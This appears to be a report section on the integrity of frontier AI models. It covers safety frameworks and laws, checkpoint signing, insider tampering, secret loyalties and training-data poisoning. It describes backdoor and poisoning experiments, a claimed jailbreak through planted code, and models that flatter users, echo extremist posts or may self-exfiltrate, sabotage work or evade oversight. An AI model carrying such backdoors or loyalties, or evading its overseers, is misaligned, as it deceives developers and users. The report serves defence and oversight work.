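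OpenAI has been extending its checks to earlier stages of development. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. A month later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, that documentation would be a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still working on the framework.

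By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a sequence of controls: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Under this sequence, security engineers contain a model before anyone has good evidence of how it behaves.

### What the companies decide for themselves

Each framework gives the company ways to depart from its own levels. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security than it recommends if it judges the existing level adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. It may also release the weights openly if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Where it cites RAND, it adopts the goals of each level but not the specific measures, so "Security level 3" at Google does not mean that every SL3 benchmark is in place.

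OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

The "Critical" rating is above High, and OpenAI says it will halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity, and needed stronger safeguards. The framework does not define adequate protection for Critical models in advance, so OpenAI had to decide both what the standard was and whether it had met it.

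Anthropic's framework leaves the company the most discretion. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a detailed critique of the February 2026 rewrite, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle. An example from November illustrates this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated research, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain.

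For a model past that threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 and a strong argument about malicious insiders. These recommendations become something like a commitment only in certain conditions, for example if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. The company plans to do the logging, alignment assessments, security research and risk reports regardless of its competitors, with outside review.

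A company can also do more than its framework requires. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that also proposed principles for legislation. Anthropic's policy lets it pause whenever it thinks fit.

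### California, New York and the European Union

Three sets of rules limit this freedom. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has substantially the same text on this point, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to all three regimes. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. The code binds only companies that sign it, and others have to show compliance another way.

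SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover both weight integrity and misaligned behaviour, and it is clearer about altered weights than OpenAI's framework or Anthropic's own plans. The developer must describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. It must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

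But it sets no minimum for either. Delaney and colleagues point out that California and New York require companies to describe their practices and then follow their own description. A developer could publish a weak plan for protecting integrity and still comply by following it. Companies become accountable for whatever they publish, and Anthropic noted in a post endorsing SB 53 that breaking those commitments can bring financial penalties. This accountability may also encourage companies to write cautiously. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a separate document for legal purposes alongside their voluntary framework. Anthropic's covers sabotage by AI and loss of control as well as weight protection.

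The EU Code goes further in combining the two sides. Its security appendix extends the duty to guard against insiders to cover "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models", as Delaney and colleagues point out. Self-exfiltration means a model copying its own weights out of the company. Under this wording, a misbehaving model is a security problem in the same way as a disloyal employee. A security team can restrict what such a model can do, but it needs evidence from alignment researchers to judge how likely the model is to attempt exfiltration or sabotage.

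The same appendix includes checks of training data for signs of tampering. Signatories must also tell the European AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This information would show where a misaligned model could corrupt the evidence about its successors.

| Risk | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Explicit: section 22757.12(a)(7); section 1421.1(g) | Explicit: Commitment 6 and Appendix 4.4 |
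| Weight alteration | Explicit: the same clauses | Implied: Appendix 4.4, sabotage |
| Training-data tampering | Absent as a separate duty | Explicit: Appendix 4.4 |
| Evaluation tampering | Implied: section 22757.12(a)(10); section 1421.1(j), evading oversight | Implied: Appendix 4.4, sabotage by models; Measure 7.1 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Explicit: the same clauses as for evaluation tampering | Explicit: Appendix 1.4, loss of control; Appendix 4.4 |

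The Code also leaves some choices to companies. Each signatory defines which attackers its security should stop, though these must include insiders. Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and they set their own criteria for acceptable risk. But unlike the two American laws, the Code fixes the objectives, so a signatory can't satisfy it merely by describing what it already does.

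It is less certain whether the European rules cover a company's internal use of its models. Delaney and colleagues think the rules arguably do, since the Code's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory, but the AI Act does not say so explicitly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address internal use directly, requiring developers to report on its risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Delaney and colleagues propose a single reporting format for all three regimes.

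### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's governor announced a limit of 72 hours when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The EU Code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model's self-exfiltration), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

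The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the reporting deadline. In California, unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can qualify without any injury, if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A company that finds a backdoor in its weights before anyone is hurt may therefore have nothing to report. The public would then learn less about tampering than about deception by models, even though tampering could cause the deception.

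Anthropic (2026) proposed closing this gap in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations for legislation. The framework would define the theft of a model's weights and any "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of them as incidents in themselves. It would not cover an engineer who skipped the approval process to fix a model's annoying habit, because that change is not malicious. Investigators might also take longer than 15 days to establish motive.

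Companies have to recognise an incident before they can report it, and the division between security and safety can make that harder. OpenAI has one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents, and either can lead to a report to the authorities. A model that behaves oddly because someone altered its weights belongs under both plans. OpenAI correctly treated the flattering version of GPT-4o as a training fault, but if a safety team treats an altered model the same way, nobody may look for an intruder.

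### What general standards contribute

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, but lets them choose which. The standards they cite are divided between safety and security in the same way as their teams. OpenAI says it draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in its approach to safety. Its security work relies on ISO 27001, the general standard for managing information security, and on outside audits.

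NIST's main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, was written for information systems of every kind, and the draft SL5 standard builds on it. Several of the catalogue's controls suit model weights well. SI-7 covers checks that software and information are unaltered, CM-3 covers the review and approval of changes, and CM-5 restricts who can make them. An enhancement to AC-3 requires two people to authorise a sensitive action. A developer that applied all of these to its checkpoints would have most of an integrity programme, but the catalogue has no test for whether a model acts as its developer intends.

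ISO 42001 covers more of the behavioural side, but through management requirements. An organisation has to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, assign responsibility for them and keep improving its processes. The standard's annex includes controls on where data came from, on testing and on monitoring systems in use. The organisation selects the controls that fit its risks and justifies the ones it leaves out. A certificate therefore shows that an auditor found a working management system, not that a particular model is safe.

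NIST has since started to adapt its security guidance to AI. In March 2025 it published an updated classification of attacks on AI systems, which includes data poisoning. In August it proposed overlays, which are sets of SP 800-53 controls tailored to particular uses, including one for AI developers. In December it released a draft profile for AI and cybersecurity. This work extends integrity controls to data and models, which ordinary security standards tend to treat like any other files. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, and it deals much more with attacks on AI systems than with faults that arise in training without an attacker.

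## Insider changes to weights, fine-tuning and instructions

A developer can combine NIST's controls on software integrity and change approval into a routine check that the model it serves is the one it approved. This check works well against an insider (someone who misuses legitimate access) who bypasses the approval process, but much less well against one who is authorised to approve changes.

### Checking a checkpoint step by step

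When fine-tuning of the coding assistant ends, a program reads the whole checkpoint and computes its hash. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash whatever the size of the file. A good hash function makes it impractical to construct a second file with the same hash.

Next, the people responsible for the release sign the hash with a private key, which should stay inside a protected device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the digital signature.

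The developer then stores the approval in a log that nobody can edit undetected. Banerjee and Aarne want this log to show who approved the deployment, what testing took place and what behaviour the developer intended.

Finally, each server computes the hash of the file it is about to load and compares it with the signed hash. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating the comparison while the model is in service, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel, because an intruder who controls a server could otherwise fake the result.

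*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained on computers scattered around the world. Each machine that generates answers for the training process downloads the latest checkpoint in pieces, assembles it and compares its SHA-256 hash with a reference hash from the training machines. If the two differ, the machine discards the file and tries the next checkpoint. Because the reference comes from the training machines, the check shows that the file arrived intact but not that the training was sound. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) builds similar checks into PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training models, to record a hash when saving a checkpoint and verify one when loading a model.

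Hashing also catches honest mistakes. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how models' internal workings develop, used public checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models. The researchers hashed every file first, because checkpoints from different training steps should never be identical. They found a problem with the version that has 2.8 billion weights, though nothing suggests an attack. Files labelled as the standard model contained the same weights as the "deduped" model, which was trained on text with repeated passages removed. Anyone comparing the two would have been comparing a model with itself. The files loaded normally and their sizes looked right, so simpler checks would have missed the error.

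*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) points out that hashes stop matching after any change to the weights, including one the developer wanted. Developers often convert a checkpoint before serving it, for example by storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs faster. The converted file needs its own hash and signature, and the developer has to control the conversion software. Otherwise staff will get used to seeing mismatches and stop investigating them.

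Adapters are small files of extra weights that a server combines with the original model. An adapter can change the model's behaviour without changing the original file or its hash, so the signed record has to list everything the server loads, including any adapters.

### When the person at fault is entitled to sign

Suppose an engineer wants the coding assistant to put security holes in its users' programs. The engineer can write to the storage that the servers load from but cannot approve releases, so they replace the approved checkpoint with one of their own. The servers compute the new file's hash, which doesn't match the approved checkpoint's, and do not load the file. Banerjee and Aarne call replacing a checkpoint in this way a model swap attack, and they consider signed checkpoints the most promising defence.

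Now suppose the same engineer is allowed to sign releases. They present the harmful fine-tune as a routine update, sign its hash and record the approval. Every server accepts the new checkpoint because the file is exactly the one an authorised person approved, so better hashing would not help. The company lacks an independent review of why the engineer made the change, what data they used and how the model's behaviour changed.

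Multi-party authorisation is meant to provide that review by requiring at least two people to approve a sensitive action. Banerjee and Aarne would extend it beyond the uses in RAND's benchmarks to cover deploying a model, altering a training dataset and updating the filters that remove bad data.

The value of two-person approval depends on what the second person sees. An approver who receives only a 64-character hash can confirm that a file exists but cannot judge whether it should be released. A useful request would include the training data, the code changes and test results from someone who did not propose the update. The developer can also divide the work so that one person trains the model, another evaluates it and a third controls the signing key. Banerjee and Aarne recommend running automated tests on every checkpoint and keeping the results with its signed record, which would help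 investigators find when a change in behaviour first appeared.

Two dishonest employees could still approve each other's changes, and a busy honest one may approve whatever a trusted colleague sends. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many integrity measures slow ordinary work, which discourages companies from adopting them. A company that releases several fine-tunes a week will be tempted to treat the second approval as a formality.

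### Why training has no stable reference hash

All these comparisons require a finished file, but during training the weights change at every step. Hashing the checkpoint from step 1,000 lets the developer confirm later that nobody has edited that saved copy, but it doesn't show what the weights should be at step 1,001.

If repeating a training run with the same data, code and random choices gave exactly the same weights, an auditor could rerun the training and compare hashes. One obstacle is that computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thousands of chips working together don't always finish in the same order, and tiny differences can grow over many steps. Software can impose a fixed order, but this usually slows training.

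Repeating the whole run would also roughly double the computing bill. Banerjee and Aarne consider replicable training promising but say it needs more research.

A provenance record, meaning a tamper-resistant account of the data, code and people behind a checkpoint, would let an auditor examine the original run instead. In its most complete form, the record would contain the following for every step:

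- the weights before and after the step
- the gradients, which are the calculated adjustments to the weights, and the internal state of the algorithm that applies them
- the training settings, the random seeds and the measured error
- the batch of data used

Banerjee and Aarne expect this to create major storage bottlenecks, and a rough calculation shows why. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving only the weights after each of 500,000 training steps would take 32 petabytes. Saving them every thousand steps would take a manageable 32 terabytes but leave long gaps between copies.

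A developer can cover the gaps by also keeping the data order and random seeds, so that an auditor can pick two saved copies and rerun the training between them. A related method, proof-of-learning, needs a training transcript, and *Training Leaves Traces* notes that checkpoints already released do not have one. A developer must therefore decide to keep these records before training starts. A rerun rarely matches exactly, so the auditor must tolerate small differences, and a careful attacker might be able to hide a change among them.

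Even an exact match would mean only that the recorded data and code produced these weights. If an insider had put poisoned data into the official dataset, rerunning the training would reproduce the damage. Investigators could still use the record to find out which data caused the problem and who added it.

### The ByteDance intern

The best-known case of an insider interfering with model training happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a model's training. It said the intern belonged to its commercial technology team and had disrupted a research project there, and that it had informed the intern's university and industry bodies.

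Posts online claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. Other posts described in detail how the intern had supposedly done it, but the company's statement did not confirm these accounts. In November of that year, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), which is the company's claim rather than an independent measure of the damage.

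The confirmed facts show only that someone in a junior position had enough access to disrupt a training project, and that ByteDance discovered it. They do not show that anyone planted hidden behaviour in a model, and ByteDance has not published a technical account from which outsiders could tell which control was missing. Tighter limits on who can change a project's code, data and running jobs would be more relevant than a signature on the finished checkpoint, which would not have prevented interference during training.

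The law may also deter insiders. In the United States, Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in cases that do not involve a foreign government. As far as they know, no court has tested whether the Act covers employees who use their authorized access to subvert a model.

### Changing the instructions instead of the weights

An insider can change a model's system prompt without a training run. The prompt is a short piece of text, a change takes effect as soon as the servers start using the new prompt, and the weights keep their approved hash.

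Both Grok incidents of early 2025 involved changes of this kind. xAI gave more detail about the second, which had led Grok to bring up South Africa. In a statement on X, it said someone had changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic, and xAI said this violated its internal policies.

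xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It did not name the person responsible or explain how they had got past the review. The public account therefore establishes that xAI considered the change unauthorised, but leaves open whether the review had a technical flaw or someone with special access simply skipped it.

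Publishing the prompt helps users notice a suspicious instruction, though they still have to trust that the published text is the text in use. xAI could strengthen this safeguard by hashing the approved prompt and having its servers check the prompt against that hash each time they load it. The check would take almost no compute, because a prompt is tiny compared with a set of weights. But software often assembles a prompt from several parts, including the date, the user's saved preferences and posts from the internet. A fixed hash can cover only the parts that don't change, so the developer must also control the code that assembles the prompt.

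A third incident, in July 2025, shows what a check for unauthorised changes would miss. Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and attributed the behaviour to an update to code that ran before the language model, not to the model itself. For 16 hours, old instructions had made the bot echo the posts it was answering too readily, including extremist ones. One instruction told it not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. xAI did not describe the update as unauthorised. If the update had gone through the normal approval process, a hash of the new code would have matched the approved version, as the hash of the flattering GPT-4o would have.

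An insider can also combine changes to weights and prompts. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor. Evaluators who tested the weights with the old prompt would not see the hidden behaviour, and a reviewer who read the new prompt might see only an odd phrase. To guard against this, a developer needs to approve the weights and the prompt as a pair and repeat its tests when either changes.

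### Secret loyalties and the people at the top

The controls described so far assume that someone honest decides what is authorised. Secret loyalties make that assumption hard to defend. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues point out that the beneficiary of a secret loyalty might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. They distinguish a secret loyalty from an open preference, such as a published rule that a model should favour its maker. Customers and regulators can object only to a rule they know about.

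Simple secret loyalties are already possible. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger built test models of three sizes, each with a loyalty that affects its behaviour only in narrow circumstances. They tried to detect these loyalties with audits that examine a model from the outside, giving auditors five levels of access and information. Auditors did better when they knew whom the model was loyal to, but their success rate remained low. Monitoring the training data worked much better, reliably identifying the poisoned examples.

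This is encouraging for a company worried about a junior employee, because someone else can inspect the data. It is less reassuring if the person responsible can decide which datasets the monitors see. The experiments also used narrow loyalties that the researchers had planted themselves, so they do not show that anyone could give a model a broad and lasting loyalty, or that monitoring would detect one.

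Behaviour alone may not reveal whether a loyalty was intended. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, which searched for Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025. xAI said it had not intended this. It explained that the model, which had no opinion of its own but could identify xAI as its maker, looked for the company's or Musk's position. Users could see the searches but could not tell from them whether anyone had trained the model to make them. Records of the training data and of changes to the prompt would be better evidence.

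Executives are a hard case because they can override controls, influence internal reviews and change the rules. An engineer who trains a model to favour the chief executive has broken company policy, but a chief executive might order the same training and rewrite the policy to permit it. An auditor reading the log might then find no violation.

Banerjee and Aarne cite corporate scandals, including Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous. The Volkswagen case closely parallels a backdoor, because the cars' software detected official tests and reduced emissions while they lasted. An integrity check would have confirmed that it was genuine Volkswagen software. Outside researchers helped expose the deception by measuring emissions on the road, in conditions the company had not chosen.

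Banerjee and Aarne judge that states are the most likely to attack the integrity of AI systems, because they have strong motives, ample resources and a record of sabotaging other important technology. They rate insiders as moderately likely, because legal penalties deter them but their access and knowledge make an attack easier to carry out. The two groups overlap, because an intelligence service may recruit an employee. Banerjee and Aarne also think that today's models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency to pursue a sophisticated secret loyalty, though models may acquire them soon.

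Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk of introducing secret loyalties. It describes the risk as especially serious when leaders have replaced their employees with obedient AI systems. A chief executive could then direct those systems to build a secretly loyal successor without any other person knowing, and that successor would pass the loyalty on to later models.

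The two rankings are compatible, because Forethought considers only secret loyalties, while Banerjee and Aarne consider every kind of attack on integrity. Both are judgements about motive and opportunity, and there is no public record of confirmed cases from which to calculate a rate. The corporate scandals show only that executives sometimes deceive the public. An executive who tried to give a model a secret loyalty at a company where people still do most of the training would probably need help from several of them, any of whom could refuse or report it. That protection weakens as AI systems take over more of the work. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior researchers also remain a risk, because they handle the data and weights directly and attract less attention than an executive would.

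One response is to define authorisation by process instead of rank. A change would count as authorised only if its real purpose was recorded and it passed a review that nobody, including the chief executive, could waive. At least one approver would have to be someone the chief executive could not dismiss. This would make a secret order harder to carry out, but the company would still decide for itself what its model should do.

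### Whose authorisation counts

A customer may disagree with the developer about that, as the US government did with Anthropic in a dispute that reached two federal courts in 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began when the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted permission to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. One of the laws it used defines that risk as the chance that an adversary may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert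 it.

In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. At a hearing in March, government lawyer Eric Hamilton said the worry was that Anthropic would go beyond raising concerns and manipulate the software so that it did not work as the department expected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that government lawyers also argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to evaluate as it would hardware.

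Anthropic replied that it could not do what the memorandum described. It gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a model is static once delivered to the department. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, it would have to train and supply a replacement model. The department and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it for use, and Anthropic does not perform or supervise those tests.

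On 27 August, the California court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour. By then the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, partly because the company had criticised the government in the press. The court found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech.

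A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result, voting two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing national security work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once prevented Claude from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. It rejected the argument that the department had punished Anthropic for its views, finding that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential. It left it to the president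 and the secretary of war to balance the risks.

The rulings concern different statutes and emphasise different kinds of influence. The California evidence is strong on whether Anthropic could alter a model after delivery. If the department holds its own copy and has recorded the hash, it can check that nobody has changed the file. But a hash does not address the fear the majority described, which was about the model's design. Anthropic is entitled to train and sign its own models, so a version it had deliberately made less useful to the military would carry a valid signature.

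The department's tests offer some protection against that. They should reveal open refusals, including the kind that the government complained about in the California case, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem, and the court saw nothing to suggest malice. Tests are less likely to find behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, but this is equally true of other developers' models. The majority held that the department's fear was reasonable, which is a lower standard than finding that Anthropic had manipulated Claude or planned to.

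Anthropic's two restrictions are also not a secret loyalty, because the company stated them in its contract terms and argued for them in public. But they show that a developer and a customer can disagree about whether the same unaltered model has been compromised. The customer may see a refusal as an unwanted function when the developer considers it a safety feature.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a precaution that does not depend on the outcome. A government could buy models from several developers and have its employees use them to check one another's work, so that it would not have to trust any single company's approval on its own.

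## Tampered training data

An attacker can also change a model's behaviour by altering its training data, before there is a finished checkpoint to sign. A hash of the weights cannot reveal this, so a defence has to start with the data. Two groups of staff usually share that job.

The security team controls who can read and change the training data files, keeps the access logs and looks for intruders. The research team chooses the sources, writes the filters that remove spam and other poor text, and runs experiments to see which mixture gives the best model. Both teams can do this work well and still let a poisoned web page through, because the page can arrive by an approved route and pass the quality filter along with billions of others. Nobody checks whether the page's author was trying to change the model unless someone assigns that task to one of the teams.

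The filters need work from both teams. Researchers write them to improve the model, but Banerjee and Aarne also want security controls around them. An attacker could evade the filters more easily by learning how they work or by swapping in a less accurate version. One option is to give each filtering stage to a separate team, so that no single insider understands the whole process. However, this makes researchers less productive, may lead to worse filters and concentrates knowledge in the few people who see everything.

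### Who can alter each kind of data

| Kind of data | Who can alter it from outside | Who can alter it from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Anyone who can publish, edit or comment on a page | Staff who run the crawler and the filters |
| Purchased data | The supplier, its contractors and anyone who breaks into its systems | Staff who import and clean the deliveries |
| Human feedback | Paid raters and, at some companies, ordinary users | Staff who write the rating instructions or turn ratings into rewards |
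| Reinforcement-learning environments | Outside firms that build the tasks | Engineers who can edit the tasks or the scoring code |
| Model-written data | Whoever trained or tampered with the model that writes it | Staff who choose the model and its prompts, and the model itself if it is misaligned |

Public web pages are the training data most exposed to tampering. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so whoever buys a lapsed address controls what later users download from it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 per cent of one such dataset, LAION-400M, at about $60.

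An attacker doesn't need to own a page either, because many sites publish comments from strangers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often such comments would reach a training set, using a simulation on archived pages. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4 per cent had comment sections. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments, and standard filters for length, language and quality kept 5.5 per cent of those. Multiplying the three figures gives the share of all pages where an inserted comment would reach the training set, about 0.13 per cent.

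That is about twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, the data behind Olmo 3. The filters removed most of the comments, but they removed pages with ordinary comments at a similar rate, so they were not detecting poison. Poison in automated adverts does not reach the training set, because the crawler's plain text leaves out the advert text.

Developers mainly buy data for fine-tuning, such as answers written by doctors or programmers. A supplier's contractors can tamper with the data they write, and the developer may never learn their names. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet fine-tuning data less strictly than web data. People expect attacks on the public web, but tampering with private datasets usually takes an insider, and companies may underestimate that risk.

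Outsiders can influence a model through human feedback without breaking in. The flattering version of GPT-4o was trained partly on users' ratings, although those users were not attackers. Banerjee and Aarne warn that attackers could use the same channel.

A reinforcement-learning environment consists of tasks, the tools for attempting them and a program that scores the attempts. The model writes its own attempts, so there may be no suspicious text for a filter to find. An edit to the scoring program could make it reward a bad habit even if every task looks harmless. But the scoring program is ordinary software that engineers can read. The two-person approval that RAND recommends for sensitive code would cover it if the developer counts scoring code as sensitive.

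A compromised model that writes training data could corrupt the next model, including by passing on a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model wrote each sample and to take particular care with text from the model they are training. Developers also use models to rewrite web pages into cleaner text. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the cruder kinds of poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. The record for a rewritten page should therefore name the original source as well as the model that rewrote it.

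### Reported cases

The best-known claim of successful poisoning outside a laboratory concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) gave the first-hand account in *Poison in the Pipeline*. According to Banerjee and Aarne's summary, Pliny, a pseudonymous security researcher, placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. Banerjee and Aarne cite the case as proof that attacks on AI integrity are already happening, and note that Pliny acted alone.

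The claim that text planted in public code influenced DeepSeek's R1 comes from the person who planted it. DeepSeek has not released R1's training data, so outsiders can't confirm that the text was in it. The model's behaviour doesn't confirm it either, because users have talked many models out of their safeguards without poisoning their training data. The case makes it plausible that one person can influence a major model through public code, but it doesn't show how large the influence was.

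Break-ins at companies that hold training data are better documented. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) that the company had confirmed a breach. Hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the hackers got into LiteLLM with a maintainer's credentials, which they had obtained by attacking a security scanner. The infected versions were available for about 40 minutes.

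An extortion group claimed to have taken about four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and a user database. The breach may also have exposed how Mercor's customers select and label their data. Meta paused its work with the company indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The damage to its business seems to have been limited. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that by July the company was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion and had bought Deeptune, an AI-training startup.

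In October, intruders twice breached Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that in the second attack, the intruders reached its development machines through a cloud provider and gained access to datasets, among other things. They also ran their own program on those machines, so they could do more than read files.

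The reports on both companies describe theft but do not mention anyone altering training data, so these were breaches of confidentiality. They still matter for integrity because an intruder who can copy a dataset may also be able to edit it. Stolen details of how a developer selects its data would help someone write poisoned data that meets the selection criteria. Mercor's position also weakens the case for using several developers' models to check one another, because models from competing companies may have learned from the same supplier's data.

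### How many documents an attacker needs

Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. If so, larger models are safer, because they train on more data and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data.

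The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and trained three models for each combination, for a total of 72. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

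The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is unpredictable, and an increase of 50 meant noticeably broken text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect.

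The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in two further experiments by Souly and colleagues. In one, they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

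Encouragingly, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued pre-training on clean text alone. They had too few runs to establish what determines how long a backdoor lasts.

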